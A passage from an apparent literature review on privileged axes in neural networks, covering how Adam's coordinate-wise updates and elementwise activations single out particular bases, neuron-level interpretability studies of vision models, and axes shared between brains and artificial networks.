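- DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, trained small ReLU classifiers on two-dimensional data. Rotating the data by less than 6 degrees changed the boundary that Adam learned from a bent line to a straight one. The straight boundary was further from the ideal one than the boundary gradient descent learned.
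- Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, separate an optimiser's choice of axes from the way it scales its steps along them. They cite a 2024 result by Maes and colleagues that Adam's advantage over gradient descent in transformers depends heavily on the axes.
- Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, made copies of a transformer that computed the same function but had rotated query and key weights, the weights that determine which tokens attend to each other. Under gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent. Under Adam, they diverged from the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%.

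Singh also shows that Adam is unaffected by reordering the coordinates or changing their signs. Elementwise tanh has exactly the same symmetries, so an optimiser and an activation function can favour the same axes for different reasons. The later papers' results support the proposed mechanism, but they concern learned weights and decision boundaries, not outliers in the residual stream.

Adam can't have caused the beams in Bird's autoencoders, which were trained with momentum gradient descent. Those networks show that an elementwise activation function is enough to make the axes special, and the small transformer shows that Adam can do so in a residual stream.

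### Individual neurons in vision networks and brains

Two earlier studies of image classifiers reached opposite conclusions about single neurons. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated a neuron with those that scored highest along a random direction. The images within each set seemed to share recognisable features, so the researchers concluded that individual neurons were no more meaningful than random directions.

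In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which compares each neuron's activity with image regions labelled with concepts such as dogs, windows or grass. They then rotated a layer's axes and repeated the measurement. The number of concepts with a matching neuron fell as the rotation increased, although the rotated representations contained the same information. Godfrey and colleagues' test on ResNet-50 used the same approach.

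The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Similar images have similar representations, so the top few images along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. Szegedy and colleagues judged those images by eye, which makes it hard to detect whether images along neuron axes have more in common than images along other directions. Bau and colleagues used the same labels and scoring rule before and after rotation, so they could measure how much better the original axes matched the labels. Their evidence is stronger, and it suggests that neuron axes are special. Neither experiment measures whether representations cluster along the axes.

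Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found axes that were consistent across people, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. This is evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, because arbitrary axes would differ from one system to the next.

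The consistency of the axes depends on what the networks share. Brown and colleagues found no unique basis across training runs, but neurons matched much better when both networks had identical, frozen early layers. Part of a neuron's role may therefore come from the layers before it.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked whether such axes are useful. They trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while either matching or avoiding the axes of a reference network in a chosen layer. The networks that matched the axes were more accurate for every layer tested, and the gap was larger for deeper layers.

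This comparison can't separate the benefit of matching from the harm of avoiding. The similarity measure also depended on the overall arrangement of the representations, so a matching network may have gained from copying that arrangement as well as the axes.

Bird's autoencoders gave the opposite result on standardised CIFAR photographs, where isotropic tanh had a lower reconstruction error than elementwise tanh at every width and depth tested. Results on unstandardised photographs were mixed. Bird suggests that the task may matter, because a classifier can merge similar images into one cluster, while an autoencoder needs the differences between them to reconstruct each one.
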